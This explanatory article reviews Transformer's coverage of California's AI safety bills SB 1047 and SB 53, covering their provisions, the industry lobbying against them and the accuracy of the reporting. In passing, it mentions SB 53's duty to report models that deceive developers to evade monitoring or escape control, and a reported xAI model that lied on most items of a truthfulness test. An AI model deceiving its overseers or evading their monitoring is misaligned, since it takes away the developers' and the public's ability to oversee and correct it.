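# Transformer's coverage of California's AI safety bills SB 1047 and SB 53

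## What were SB 1047 and SB 53, and what is Transformer?

Transformer is a newsletter and news site on the politics of artificial intelligence (AI). The journalist Shakeel Hashim founded it and edits it from London. In 2024 and 2025 it covered two California bills to regulate the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both bills. The first, Senate Bill (SB) 1047, would have given those companies safety duties and made them liable for breaches. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Its successor, SB 53, mainly requires large developers to publish and follow their safety policies. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

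### The publication

Transformer began as a private weekly email summarizing AI news, which Hashim, a former news editor at The Economist, sent for about a year to several hundred people in government, universities and non-profits. He opened it to everyone in 2024. The launch post described it as a digest "specifically targeted at policymakers" and focused on AI safety, the field concerned with preventing severe harm from AI systems. Hashim called the newsletter "unashamedly opinionated" and wrote that AI needs regulation. He also disclosed a past job as head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism and a fellowship partly paid for by a large funder of AI safety work.

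Transformer publishes a Weekly Briefing, usually on Fridays, that combines a lead commentary with short news items. It also publishes longer, separate articles on single subjects. During the fight over SB 1047, most of its coverage of the bill appeared in the briefings. For the period between 10 July and 6 September 2024, the site's contents list shows three briefings with the bill in their headlines and one separate article about it, on the tech companies and investors trying to stop it.

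That balance changed in September 2025, when Hashim announced "Transformer 2.0". According to the relaunch post, a "(mostly) one-person, once-a-week newsletter" was becoming a team of reporters and editors. Jasper Jackson joined as managing editor, Jamie Condliffe took charge of a new opinion section, and Celia Ford became the reporter for the San Francisco Bay Area. Transformer kept the Weekly Briefing and added many more features and analyses. Ford's first piece was about SB 53, which the legislature was finishing at the time of the relaunch. By 2 December 2025 the newsletter had more than 13,000 subscribers, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry.

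### SB 1047 in its final form

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. In California, a bill's "sponsors" are outside groups that help shape it and campaign for it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official analysis from that spring, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), lists three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The bill changed a good deal between spring and August, so articles from those months may describe provisions that were later removed, such as the spring draft's requirement that developers certify a model's safety under penalty of perjury. The description below is based on the text that reached Newsom's desk, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

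The bill applied to a model if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also applied to a company that spent more than $10 million on further training, or fine-tuning, such a model. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but the $100 million minimum would have risen only with inflation.

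Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build in the ability to promptly shut down every copy under its own control, and write a safety framework, which the bill called a "safety and security protocol". The framework had to state how the developer would test for dangerous abilities and under what conditions it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish a redacted version and give the state's Attorney General the full text on request.

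Before releasing a model, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and to record its test results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from serious crimes that a model committed with little human oversight; or other harm of similar severity. SB 1047 barred the developer from releasing the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, while SB 53 has no equivalent ban.

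Afterwards the developer had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, send the Attorney General a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior officer, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Developers would have been liable if they failed to take "reasonable care", the lower of the two standards that successive drafts had used. Courts would have weighed four factors: the quality of the developer's safety framework, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with rival developers' frameworks, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. No factor was conclusive, so a company could have followed its own framework fully and still lost. The Attorney General could have sued for damages and court orders. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could also have faced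 a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

SB 1047 would have protected employees from retaliation if they took concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. It would have given the same protection to contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risks, and would have covered warnings about models too small to fall under the rest of the bill. It would also have set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models and started planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

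The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May 2024, by 32 votes to 1 according to California Compute's account of the veto. The Assembly passed an amended version on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the amendments the next day. An encyclopedia entry under the bill's full name, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, gives those votes as 48 to 16 and 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed the bill a month later.

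### The working group

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected chiefly to a law that selected models by their size and cost, and wrote that he would not accept one without "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. According to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), he asked three people that same day to help provide this analysis: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of California's Supreme Court; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. The three led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published a draft report in March 2025, took comments, and released its final report on 17 June.

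*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position for or against any bill, but it gave a fairly pointed answer to the question Newsom had raised. It counted simulations, adversarial testing and comparisons with earlier industries as evidence, along with harm that has already happened, and remarked that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. It also judged that the evidence had grown since the veto, in part from the companies' own reports. For example, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists.

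Bommasani and colleagues' histories of tobacco and oil describe companies that misrepresented or withheld what they knew about the harm their products did, though they did not ascribe the same motives to AI companies. From these cases they drew a policy of "trust but verify", which meant using the industry's expertise while having outsiders check its claims. They wanted safety practices published, whistleblowers protected, independent evaluators given legal cover, and a system for reporting incidents after release. They called thresholds such as computing power "often imperfect but necessary", a milder view than the one in the veto message.

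### How the report became SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025. The history in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows the Senate passing it 37 to 0 on 28 May, three weeks before the working group finished its report. That unanimous vote was on a much smaller bill, about whistleblowers and CalCompute. Wiener added the transparency rules in the Assembly on 8 July. An analysis from that month by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes the new version as an attempt to carry out the working group's recommendations. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which had also sponsored SB 1047, sponsored SB 53 with the Secure AI Project.

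The opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) draw on the report, repeating one of its eight principles almost word for word and adapting several others. The report lists whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments of transparency. The statute repeats that sentence but omits third-party evaluations. By then, the legislature had removed a requirement for independent audits.

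The July version of SB 53 set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 100 people dead or seriously injured, and the final version lowered it to 50. A second analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) from 11 September, lists the late concessions to the bill's opponents, which included raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Assembly passed the amended bill 59 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate concurred 29 to 8 the next day.

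### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations, despite Newsom's earlier complaint, but drops the training-cost test. Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above that threshold is a "frontier developer". Operations used in later fine-tuning count towards the total. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

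A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework (the statute calls it a "frontier AI framework"). The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it does then, whether and how it uses outside assessors, how it guards unreleased models against theft, and how it handles risks from models it runs only internally. The law sets no minimum standard for these practices, but it requires the company to review the framework every year and to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days of any material change.

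Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. A smaller frontier developer's report mostly lists basic product details, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of its models, normally every three months.

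All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most of the listed incidents involve actual harm, such as injury after a developer loses control of a model. But developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, even if nobody is harmed, when the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour.

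"Catastrophic risk" itself has a long definition. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. (The Assembly committee's own synopsis shortens this to 50 deaths, which is not quite the same.) The model must also have done one of three things:

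- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

Harm from information that was already publicly available in much the same form does not count, and neither does a fall in share prices.

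SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrower than SB 1047's. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and leaves out contractors. Large developers must also give those employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns.

Only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalty, which runs up to $1 million per violation. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, the fine for one violation is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that skips its transparency report breaks the law without risking this fine. A large developer can be fined for failing to publish or report what the law requires, making materially false statements, or breaking its own safety framework. This last ground gives otherwise voluntary promises some legal force. The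 law adds no liability for harm a model causes, which Senator Scott Wiener's office stressed in *What They Are Saying* while the bill awaited Newsom's decision.

| | SB 1047 (final text) | SB 53 (enacted text) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 training operations and $100 million in training cost; some costly fine-tuned versions | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
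| Duties | Safety framework, shutdown capability, testing, no release at unreasonable risk, incident reports within 72 hours | Public safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| Liability | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm, with damages for violations | No new liability for harm |
| Audits | Yearly third-party audit from 2026 | None |
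| Enforcement | Attorney General; up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or imminent danger | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation |
| Outcome | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 |

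## What did Transformer report about the campaign against SB 1047, and was it right?

Transformer covered the fight over SB 1047 mainly as a story about lobbying. Its first separate article on the bill, "Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill", appeared on 10 July 2024. It reported that a16z and the start-up incubator Y Combinator had joined several trade groups in trying to stop the bill. This was accurate, and the companies opposed the bill openly. In June, the a16z partner Anjney Midha (2024) had asked listeners of *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* to call their assembly members and tell them to vote no. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) had already listed the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress among the opponents.

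Over the next two months, Transformer was usually right about who opposed the bill and what financial ties they had. It said much less about the opponents' arguments, some of which were better than its coverage implied. In September it accused a16z of lying, but the evidence supports only part of that accusation.

### Money and motives

Five days after the first article, Hashim reported that the American Edge Project had spent between $150,000 and $190,000 since February on Facebook ads against AI regulation. The figures in Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* come from Meta's ad library. More than 150 ads warned that regulation would hurt small businesses or let China overtake the United States. Meta had given the group $38 million in the 2019 and 2020 fiscal years. Hashim acknowledged that another $47.5 million came later from a source the group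 did not have to name, so "Meta-funded" in the headline is based on the earlier funding. He printed a reply from the group's chief executive, but Meta did not answer him. He also quoted the label "attack dog" from Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*, a critical report on the group's earlier campaign against antitrust law.

The article is solid, but it has little to do with California. Hashim did not mention SB 1047 in it, and the template letter that the ads promoted was a complaint about legislation "in Washington".

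The Weekly Briefing of 9 August is a better example of how Transformer treated the bill's opponents. That week Fei-Fei Li, later one of the leaders of Newsom's working group, criticised the bill in Fortune, and Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress, told Wiener in a letter that it "would not be good for our state". Transformer pointed out that Li had not disclosed that her new company had raised $100 million from investors including a16z, and that Lofgren's biggest donor was Google, which also opposed the bill. It added that Lofgren's letter had leaked through a tweet by Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, "perhaps suggesting" that the firm had helped write or distribute it.

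The remark about Li is fair, since Fortune's readers would have wanted to know. The remark about Lofgren is weaker. US law bars companies from giving money directly to federal candidates, so calling a company a candidate's "biggest donor" normally means that gifts from its employees and its political action committee add up to the largest total. Lofgren also represents part of Silicon Valley. Casado's tweet showed only that he had a copy of the letter.

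These ties don't show whether Li and Lofgren were right, and the briefing left out almost all of their reasoning. Lofgren wrote in her letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats published, that she supported some of the bill's provisions, but the briefing did not mention this. It gave one sentence to a 14-page letter from a16z and more space to the bill's supporters. Hashim quoted a joint letter by four well-known academics, as well as Wiener and a software entrepreneur. He also cited a poll in which 65 percent of Californians backed the bill, but did not say that the AI Policy Institute, which commissioned it, argues for AI regulation.

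Transformer also gave some coverage to the supporters' interests. On 26 July it reported that Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher who had advised on the bill, was giving up his stake in Gray Swan, an AI safety company. Critics had accused him of having a financial interest in regulation.

Hashim then took a break, and the next briefing appeared on 6 September, with "a wave of endorsements for SB 1047" in its headline. During those four weeks, Wiener made the last large amendments, OpenAI came out against the bill, and both houses passed it.

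### Where the companies stood

By the time of the veto, Transformer had reported that a16z, Y Combinator, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill. It had described Meta as one of the most vocal opponents of AI regulation in general. Meta clearly opposed SB 1047 too. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to lawmakers that the bill would "make the AI ecosystem less safe" and endanger open-source models, which anyone may download and modify, in a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory. By contrast, xAI's founder, Elon Musk, backed the bill in late August, as Hetzner reported in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (2024).

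On 26 July Transformer wrote that Anthropic "came out against SB 1047 in its current form". Three days earlier, Anthropic (2024) had written to the legislature that it "does not support SB 1047 in its current form". But it had headed the letter "Support if amended" and promised to support the bill if the legislature made all the changes it proposed. It did not use "oppose unless amended", another formula used by lobbyists in Sacramento. Transformer described the main changes but left out the heading and the promise. Its sentence was defensible, but it gave the impression that Anthropic was fighting the bill when the company was negotiating changes to it.

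Anthropic wanted the legislature to drop a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and to stop the state from suing over the content of safety frameworks before any harm had occurred. It also asked for the removal of all references to perjury and for 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours. Wiener dropped the regulator and the references to perjury, partly accepted the limit on lawsuits, and kept the 72-hour deadline, although SB 53 later allowed 15 days. On 21 August, while Transformer was on its break, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this". Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story* counted that as support, which slightly overstates Anthropic's position.

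### What a16z and Y Combinator got wrong

In September, after the bill had passed, Hashim and the journalist Garrison Lovely attacked the opposition campaign in an article titled *Lies and deception*. Hashim and Lovely (2024) argued that a16z had built its success on "misleading claims and outright lies". Most of the claims date from June to August, when the legislature was rewriting the disputed passages, so a fair test has to check each claim against the bill's wording at the time.

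The table compares three versions of SB 1047: the bill as amended on 5 June; the wording that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed on 18 June, which entered the bill two days later; and the final text. A "covered model" is one large enough to fall under the bill. A "derivative" is a copy of such a model, modified or not.

| | 5 June | 20 June to mid-August | Final text |
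|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of caution | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| What the developer must be able to shut down | Copies on computers under the control of the developer or a computing-cluster operator, with openly licensed models exempt | "A covered model", and derivatives "controlled by a developer" | Covered models and derivatives "controlled by a developer" |
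| Certification under penalty of perjury | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning that makes someone responsible for a new model | More than 25% of the original model's computing power | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |

Hashim and Lovely were right about the claim they put first. Midha had said in the June interview that developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for any of the dangerous purposes in the bill. The bill at the time required reasonable assurance, which it defined as something that "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". An amendment on 5 June had added both that definition and the $100 million threshold. Midha discussed the threshold in the same interview, so he knew about at least part of the amendment.

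Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), published two days before the veto, also checks the opponents' claims and reaches the same conclusion on this point.

Hashim and Lovely made a small mistake of their own when they wrote that the bill "only ever asked for" reasonable assurance. Until 5 June it had also called for tests that could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a dangerous capability. That is closer to what Midha described, though still not proof. In its August letter to Wiener, a16z (2024) dropped the claim about proof and made the better argument that the bill never defined reasonable assurance, only explained what it was not. Brookings also found the term less well established in law than reasonable care, the standard that replaced it.

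Y Combinator's claim about jail was false as well. In a letter it organised for start-up founders, it warned that the penalty of perjury could send developers to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". In California, a person commits perjury only by stating as true something they know to be false. Wiener (2024) pointed out on 1 July, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, that a wrong prediction is not enough. The June text even excused a good-faith error about whether a model qualified for an exemption, if the developer reported it in time and stopped running the model until it complied with the other rules.

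However, Hashim and Lovely cut the opening words about perjury when they quoted Y Combinator's sentence, and they never used the word elsewhere. Readers could not have learned from the article that until August the bill had contained a perjury clause, which the founders had exaggerated.

a16z was mostly wrong about start-ups. Hashim and Lovely replied that the bill was aimed at models costing more than $100 million to train, "hardly the domain of small companies". In August a16z had objected that many AI start-ups, including some of its own, had raised well over $100 million to train models. Raising that much does not show that any of them spent it on computing power for a single model. Midha had also asked whether salaries and data would count towards the threshold, but the bill counted only computing power.

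The August letter makes a plainer error about the bill's figure of 3 × 10^25 operations, which applied to the computing power someone used to fine-tune a model that was already covered. a16z instead counted the whole original training of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's GPT-4, and wrote that at least three existing models exceeded the figure. The letter also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. As Brookings noted, the bill's definition of a developer included only people who did the original training or a very large amount of fine-tuning.

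Still, a16z was correct that the July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. Anthropic had noticed the same gap and proposed $10 million, which the legislature adopted. a16z also warned that a start-up could suddenly lose access to the covered model its product was built on if a court ordered the model shut down. The $100 million threshold does not remove this indirect risk, though people could reasonably disagree about how serious it was.

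### Where the opponents had a point

According to Hashim and Lovely, the second large falsehood was that the shutdown rule would kill open-source AI. A developer cannot switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded, so the worry was that a law requiring it to be able to do so would prevent it from releasing the model at all.

Hashim and Lovely answered by quoting Wiener, who had written that the bill never required developers to keep control over "derivative models no longer in their control" and that a recent amendment made this "crystal clear". The amendment did not make it clear. The 5 June version had limited the rule to computers controlled by the developer or a cluster operator, and had exempted openly licensed models. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explained the exemption at the time as a response to the open-source community. The 20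 June version applied the words "controlled by a developer" to derivatives but not to "a covered model", so a16z could write in August that the rule applied to covered models "whether in the control of the developer or not".

Wiener's reading was still the more natural one. The bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the rule would not have applied to a downloaded copy. The Assembly committee agreed and told the open-source community that it could "rest easy". But a lawyer advising Meta would have been right to ask for clearer wording, which the legislature added in August. Brookings calls this case "more ambiguous" than the others, which seems right. Hashim and Lovely, however, wrote that Li had "falsely argued" that the rule would devastate open source, although she made the argument before the legislature clarified the wording.

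They may also have attributed it to the wrong opponent. The phrase "de facto ban on open-source AI development" comes from the Y Combinator letter, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Midha instead predicted that the bill's legal risks would crush open-source research. That prediction is harder to dismiss. Brookings notes that people can strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and that a jury might find it careless to release a dangerous model without restrictions. It adds that ordinary negligence law might lead to the same result without SB 1047.

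In the June interview, a16z's interviewer said that the bill would impose "civil and in some cases criminal liability on model developers", which was true but incomplete. Hashim and Lovely objected that a16z had not explained that "this liability" applied only to people who intentionally lied to the government. They were right about criminal liability but wrong about civil liability, since the state could seek civil penalties for other violations too. And a16z did say in the interview's introduction that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the regulator could lead to jail for perjury. Midha's reply was the misleading part, because he spoke as if developers would face criminal charges when "downstream users do something bad".

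In August a16z made the argument more carefully. It said executives would have to swear to estimates of how large a risk was and how well their precautions would work, and might list every imaginable danger to protect themselves. Brookings thought convictions were unlikely but reported a warning that an ambitious prosecutor could abuse the clause.

Hashim and Lovely relied heavily on Wiener and his allies for their rebuttals, and Wiener was not always accurate either. He told a16z that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and "a catastrophe then occurs". But in a letter later that month, Anthropic wrote that the bill allowed the state to seek large penalties when no harm had occurred, and Brookings confirms that this was true before the August amendments.

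The same reliance misled Hashim and Lovely about a letter from several members of Congress, including Lofgren. The members had complained that the bill forced companies to follow voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and that the guidance did not yet exist. Hashim and Lovely called this a lie, on the word of Sunny Gandhi, whom they introduced as a cosponsor of the bill. But the 5 June text had required developers to "implement all covered guidance", which it defined to include guidance from NIST. By late July, according to Anthropic, developers only had to "consider" official guidance. On this point the members of Congress were out of date rather than lying.

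The last claim was that the bill had been written without "serious collaboration from AI's expert developers, investors or researchers". Hashim and Lovely responded by naming Hendrycks and pointing to more than a hundred supporters at the leading AI companies. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) had reported that about 120 current and former employees supported the bill. But their support came after it had passed, so it is little evidence of who helped to write it. Hendrycks is a respected researcher, but he also directs the Center for AI Safety, whose affiliated action fund sponsored the bill, and Hashim and Lovely do not mention this.

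Wiener had better evidence. He had published an outline of the bill in September 2023, five months before introducing it, and Y Combinator was one of the first organisations he asked for comments. People could disagree about whether this was "serious collaboration", but a16z's portrayal of the bill as written in isolation was at least misleading.

### Was it lying?

A lie is a statement that the speaker knows to be false. Hashim and Lovely showed that some of the campaign's statements were false. They offered mainly a motive as evidence of intent, saying that the opponents had put "their personal profits" before the truth. They had no internal documents or accounts from former employees to show what anyone at a16z or Y Combinator believed.

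The article could have made a stronger case from the dates. Midha had seen part of the June amendment when he made the claim about proof. After 1 July both organisations had Wiener's corrections in writing, and by 2 August a16z was quoting the definition of reasonable assurance to him. Anyone at the firm who repeated the claim after that would have had little excuse. But the article doesn't cite anyone there repeating it, and a16z's letter suggests that the firm had moved on to other arguments.

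Hashim and Lovely used the word "lie" loosely. In 2023 a16z had told President Biden that researchers had "resolved" the black-box problem, which is that nobody can fully explain how AI models reach their outputs. This was badly wrong, and Casado later retracted it. Hashim and Lovely describe the retraction as "confessing the lie", although a person who withdraws a false statement may have made an honest mistake. Their wording is odd in an article that, in effect, defends a perjury clause on the ground that honest mistakes do not count.

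Transformer asked a16z and Casado for comment and reported that neither responded. But the article did not mention a16z's letter of 2 August, which answered several of the same charges at length and which Transformer had noted in its own briefing that month. The article also conceded that there was "a reasonable case" against the bill and named two writers, Timothy Lee and Dean Ball, as critics who had argued in good faith, but it did not describe their arguments.

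Anthropic, which agreed with the bill's aims, gave a less dramatic explanation for the strong opposition, telling Newsom that the bill's supporters had failed "until very late in the process" to take seriously the need to avoid unnecessary burdens.

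## How did Transformer cover SB 53?

In early September 2025, while the Assembly was still amending SB 53, Celia Ford analysed the bill in Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. The Weekly Briefing of 5 September, *SB 53 might actually pass*, carried a shorter version. Ford wrote that SB 53 was much weaker than SB 1047 and would probably become law, and she was right about both. She was less accurate about which companies the law would cover and how violations would be detected.

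### From liability to transparency

Ford's main point was that SB 1047 would have held companies liable for catastrophic harm, whereas SB 53 requires them to publish and follow safety policies. Most of the large developers already published such documents, "albeit inconsistently", so the bigger change was the requirement to follow them. She traced the shift to Newsom's working group, whose report did not seriously discuss liability. But she wrote that the group's recommendations "mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had just vetoed", which overstates the similarity. The group did not recommend SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models or its requirement that companies build in the ability to shut models down.

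SB 53 might still bring back liability indirectly. Ford argued that once companies publish their safety policies, judges and juries can use them in lawsuits to decide what counts as an "industry standard" or "reasonable care". SB 1047 would have directed courts to do this. Under SB 53, it would happen only if someone sued under existing law. Ford cited no lawyer or case to support the argument, but it is plausible.

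Ford was most critical of the loss of independent audits, which would have begun in 2030 but were removed by legislators the week before she wrote. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) confirms the removal and lists it first among changes meant "to address opposition concerns". Ford wrote that without the audits, enforcement was more "trust" than "verify", a play on the working group's motto. Anthropic (2025), which endorsed the bill on 8 September, wrote by contrast that SB 53 put "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure. Ford's reading is closer to that of the working group, which wanted outsiders to check what companies disclosed.

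Ford added that catching a company in breach of its own policy "would depend almost entirely on someone inside choosing to speak up". This underrates what outsiders can do with published documents. A month later, Transformer itself reported that xAI had broken its safety policy, which capped a model's rate of lying on a truthfulness test at 50 percent. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 had lied 71.9 percent of the time, so comparing the policy with the score was enough to show the breach.

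In February 2026, with SB 53 in force, a watchdog called The Midas Project similarly accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without precautions that OpenAI's own safety framework required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it had complied, and the Attorney General's office would not comment. Ford's warning applies better to a company that publishes a false result or leaves out a bad one, because outsiders then have nothing to compare.

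### Quieter lobbying

The opponents, who had campaigned in public in 2024, mostly took their complaints to Wiener's office in 2025, Ford reported. They said the bill would create needless paperwork, expose trade secrets and add to a patchwork of state laws. Ford named no source for where they complained, writing only "we're told".

The official record fits her account fairly well. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as opponents, and said three other trade associations would oppose the bill unless it was amended. Its summary did not mention OpenAI, Meta or a16z, but Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* reported that OpenAI and Meta had both lobbied against the bill.

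Ford also quoted Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said some of the critics were "just never going to be happy". She described Encode as an AI advocacy non-profit, but should also have told readers that it was one of the bill's sponsors.

On 11 August, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom asking him to treat developers as compliant with California's rules "when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework". He gave the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as an example. Under his proposal, a safety agreement with a US federal agency would also count.

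Ford described this as a "free pass" for companies that followed "looser" rules elsewhere. That is hard to reconcile with Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires*, which in July had called SB 53 an "even lighter touch version" of the same code. Each description is partly right, because SB 53 requires companies to publish more, but the EU code requires more of them when they assess risks, including outside evaluation in some cases.

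Under Lehane's proposal, a company could have satisfied California by signing the EU code, which, as Ford noted, does not oblige it to publish its safety framework in full, so Californians would have lost much of what SB 53 was meant to provide. There was still a reasonable case for the request, because a company that had signed the code would already have to write a framework, and doing similar work for several governments costs money without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic also said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones.

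Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, doubted that the company cared much about harmonising rules. He wrote that it had "literally never laid out a set of coherent principles" for federal regulation, and he suspected that its real aim was to "make the number of bills go down". Ford quoted him at length, and also quoted an unnamed OpenAI employee who was "concerned about the vibes" of the company's statements. For OpenAI's side, she quoted one sentence from Lehane's letter and no reply from the company to Brundage.

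Ford also reported two new super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns. Meta had set up one for California, while a16z and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman backed the other, Leading the Future. Later that month, Transformer's *The UN can take on AI without Trump* reported another Meta group, which planned to spend "tens of millions" supporting candidates friendly to the industry. These groups were preparing for future elections and laws across the country, so they are better evidence of how the companies felt about state regulation in general than of what the companies did about SB 53.

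Ford wrote that the first two groups wanted to discourage AI regulation "at all costs". In May 2026, however, an arm of Leading the Future endorsed an Illinois safety law stricter than SB 53, though only after the state's legislators had passed it.

The same Weekly Briefing that summarised Ford's article also reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed some of its critics, including Calvin and The Midas Project. OpenAI was in a legal battle with Elon Musk and suspected that he was behind these critics. Calvin said the company was in a "paranoid bubble". In October, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* relayed NBC News's finding that OpenAI had subpoenaed more non-profits than first reported and had failed to find links to Musk. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said the subpoena to Encode "doesn't seem great". Transformer also noted that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer,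 had defended the subpoenas, but it did not give his reasons.

### Who backed the bill

Anthropic was the only leading developer to endorse SB 53, partly for competitive reasons. It said that it and several rivals already published most of what the bill required, but that companies might "dial back" their safety work as the race got harder. A law would stop any of them from gaining an advantage by disclosing less. Anthropic also thought the bill could go further. It wanted more detail about safety tests and regulators with the power to update the rules, but it did not ask for the audits to be restored. The final law gives regulators less power than Anthropic wanted. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) noted that the state's technology department will recommend changes every year, which leaves the legislature to make them.

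After the endorsement, Transformer asked "all the other frontier AI developers" whether they would endorse SB 53 too. *What Ted Cruz’s SANDBOX Act would actually do* reported that none did. This was useful reporting, but Transformer gave the result only one sentence and didn't name the companies or separate those that declined from those that never answered. A company that stays silent about a bill may oppose it or may just not want to take a position.

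### The signing and Ball's forecast

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI and a prominent critic of SB 1047, had told Ford that he was "roughly 75%" confident Newsom would sign SB 53 by the end of September. In the last full week of the month, Newsom said publicly that a bill on his desk "strikes the right balance", and Transformer reported that he would probably sign. He signed SB 53 on 29 September.

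One correct forecast doesn't tell us much about a forecaster, since someone who says 75 percent should be wrong a quarter of the time. But Ball's forecast was harder to get right than it might seem, because it required Newsom to sign before his deadline, which Ford gave as 15 October. Ball must therefore have thought the chance that Newsom would sign at all was higher than 75 percent. Transformer was more cautious in its headlines than Ball, its best source, writing that the bill "might stand a chance" and "might actually pass".

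Ball doubted that the average American would trust AI companies more because of "mandatory disclosures about how they mitigate biorisk", but he thought the bill could still be worth passing.

Hashim covered the signing in Transformer's *OpenAI's descent into slop*, a Weekly Briefing that led with commentary on OpenAI's new video app. He called SB 53 "hardly burdensome", crediting Ford, and also "a meaningful step towards good AI governance". Both can be true because, as Anthropic also argued, if companies already do most of what a law requires, complying takes little extra work, but the law makes it harder for them to stop.

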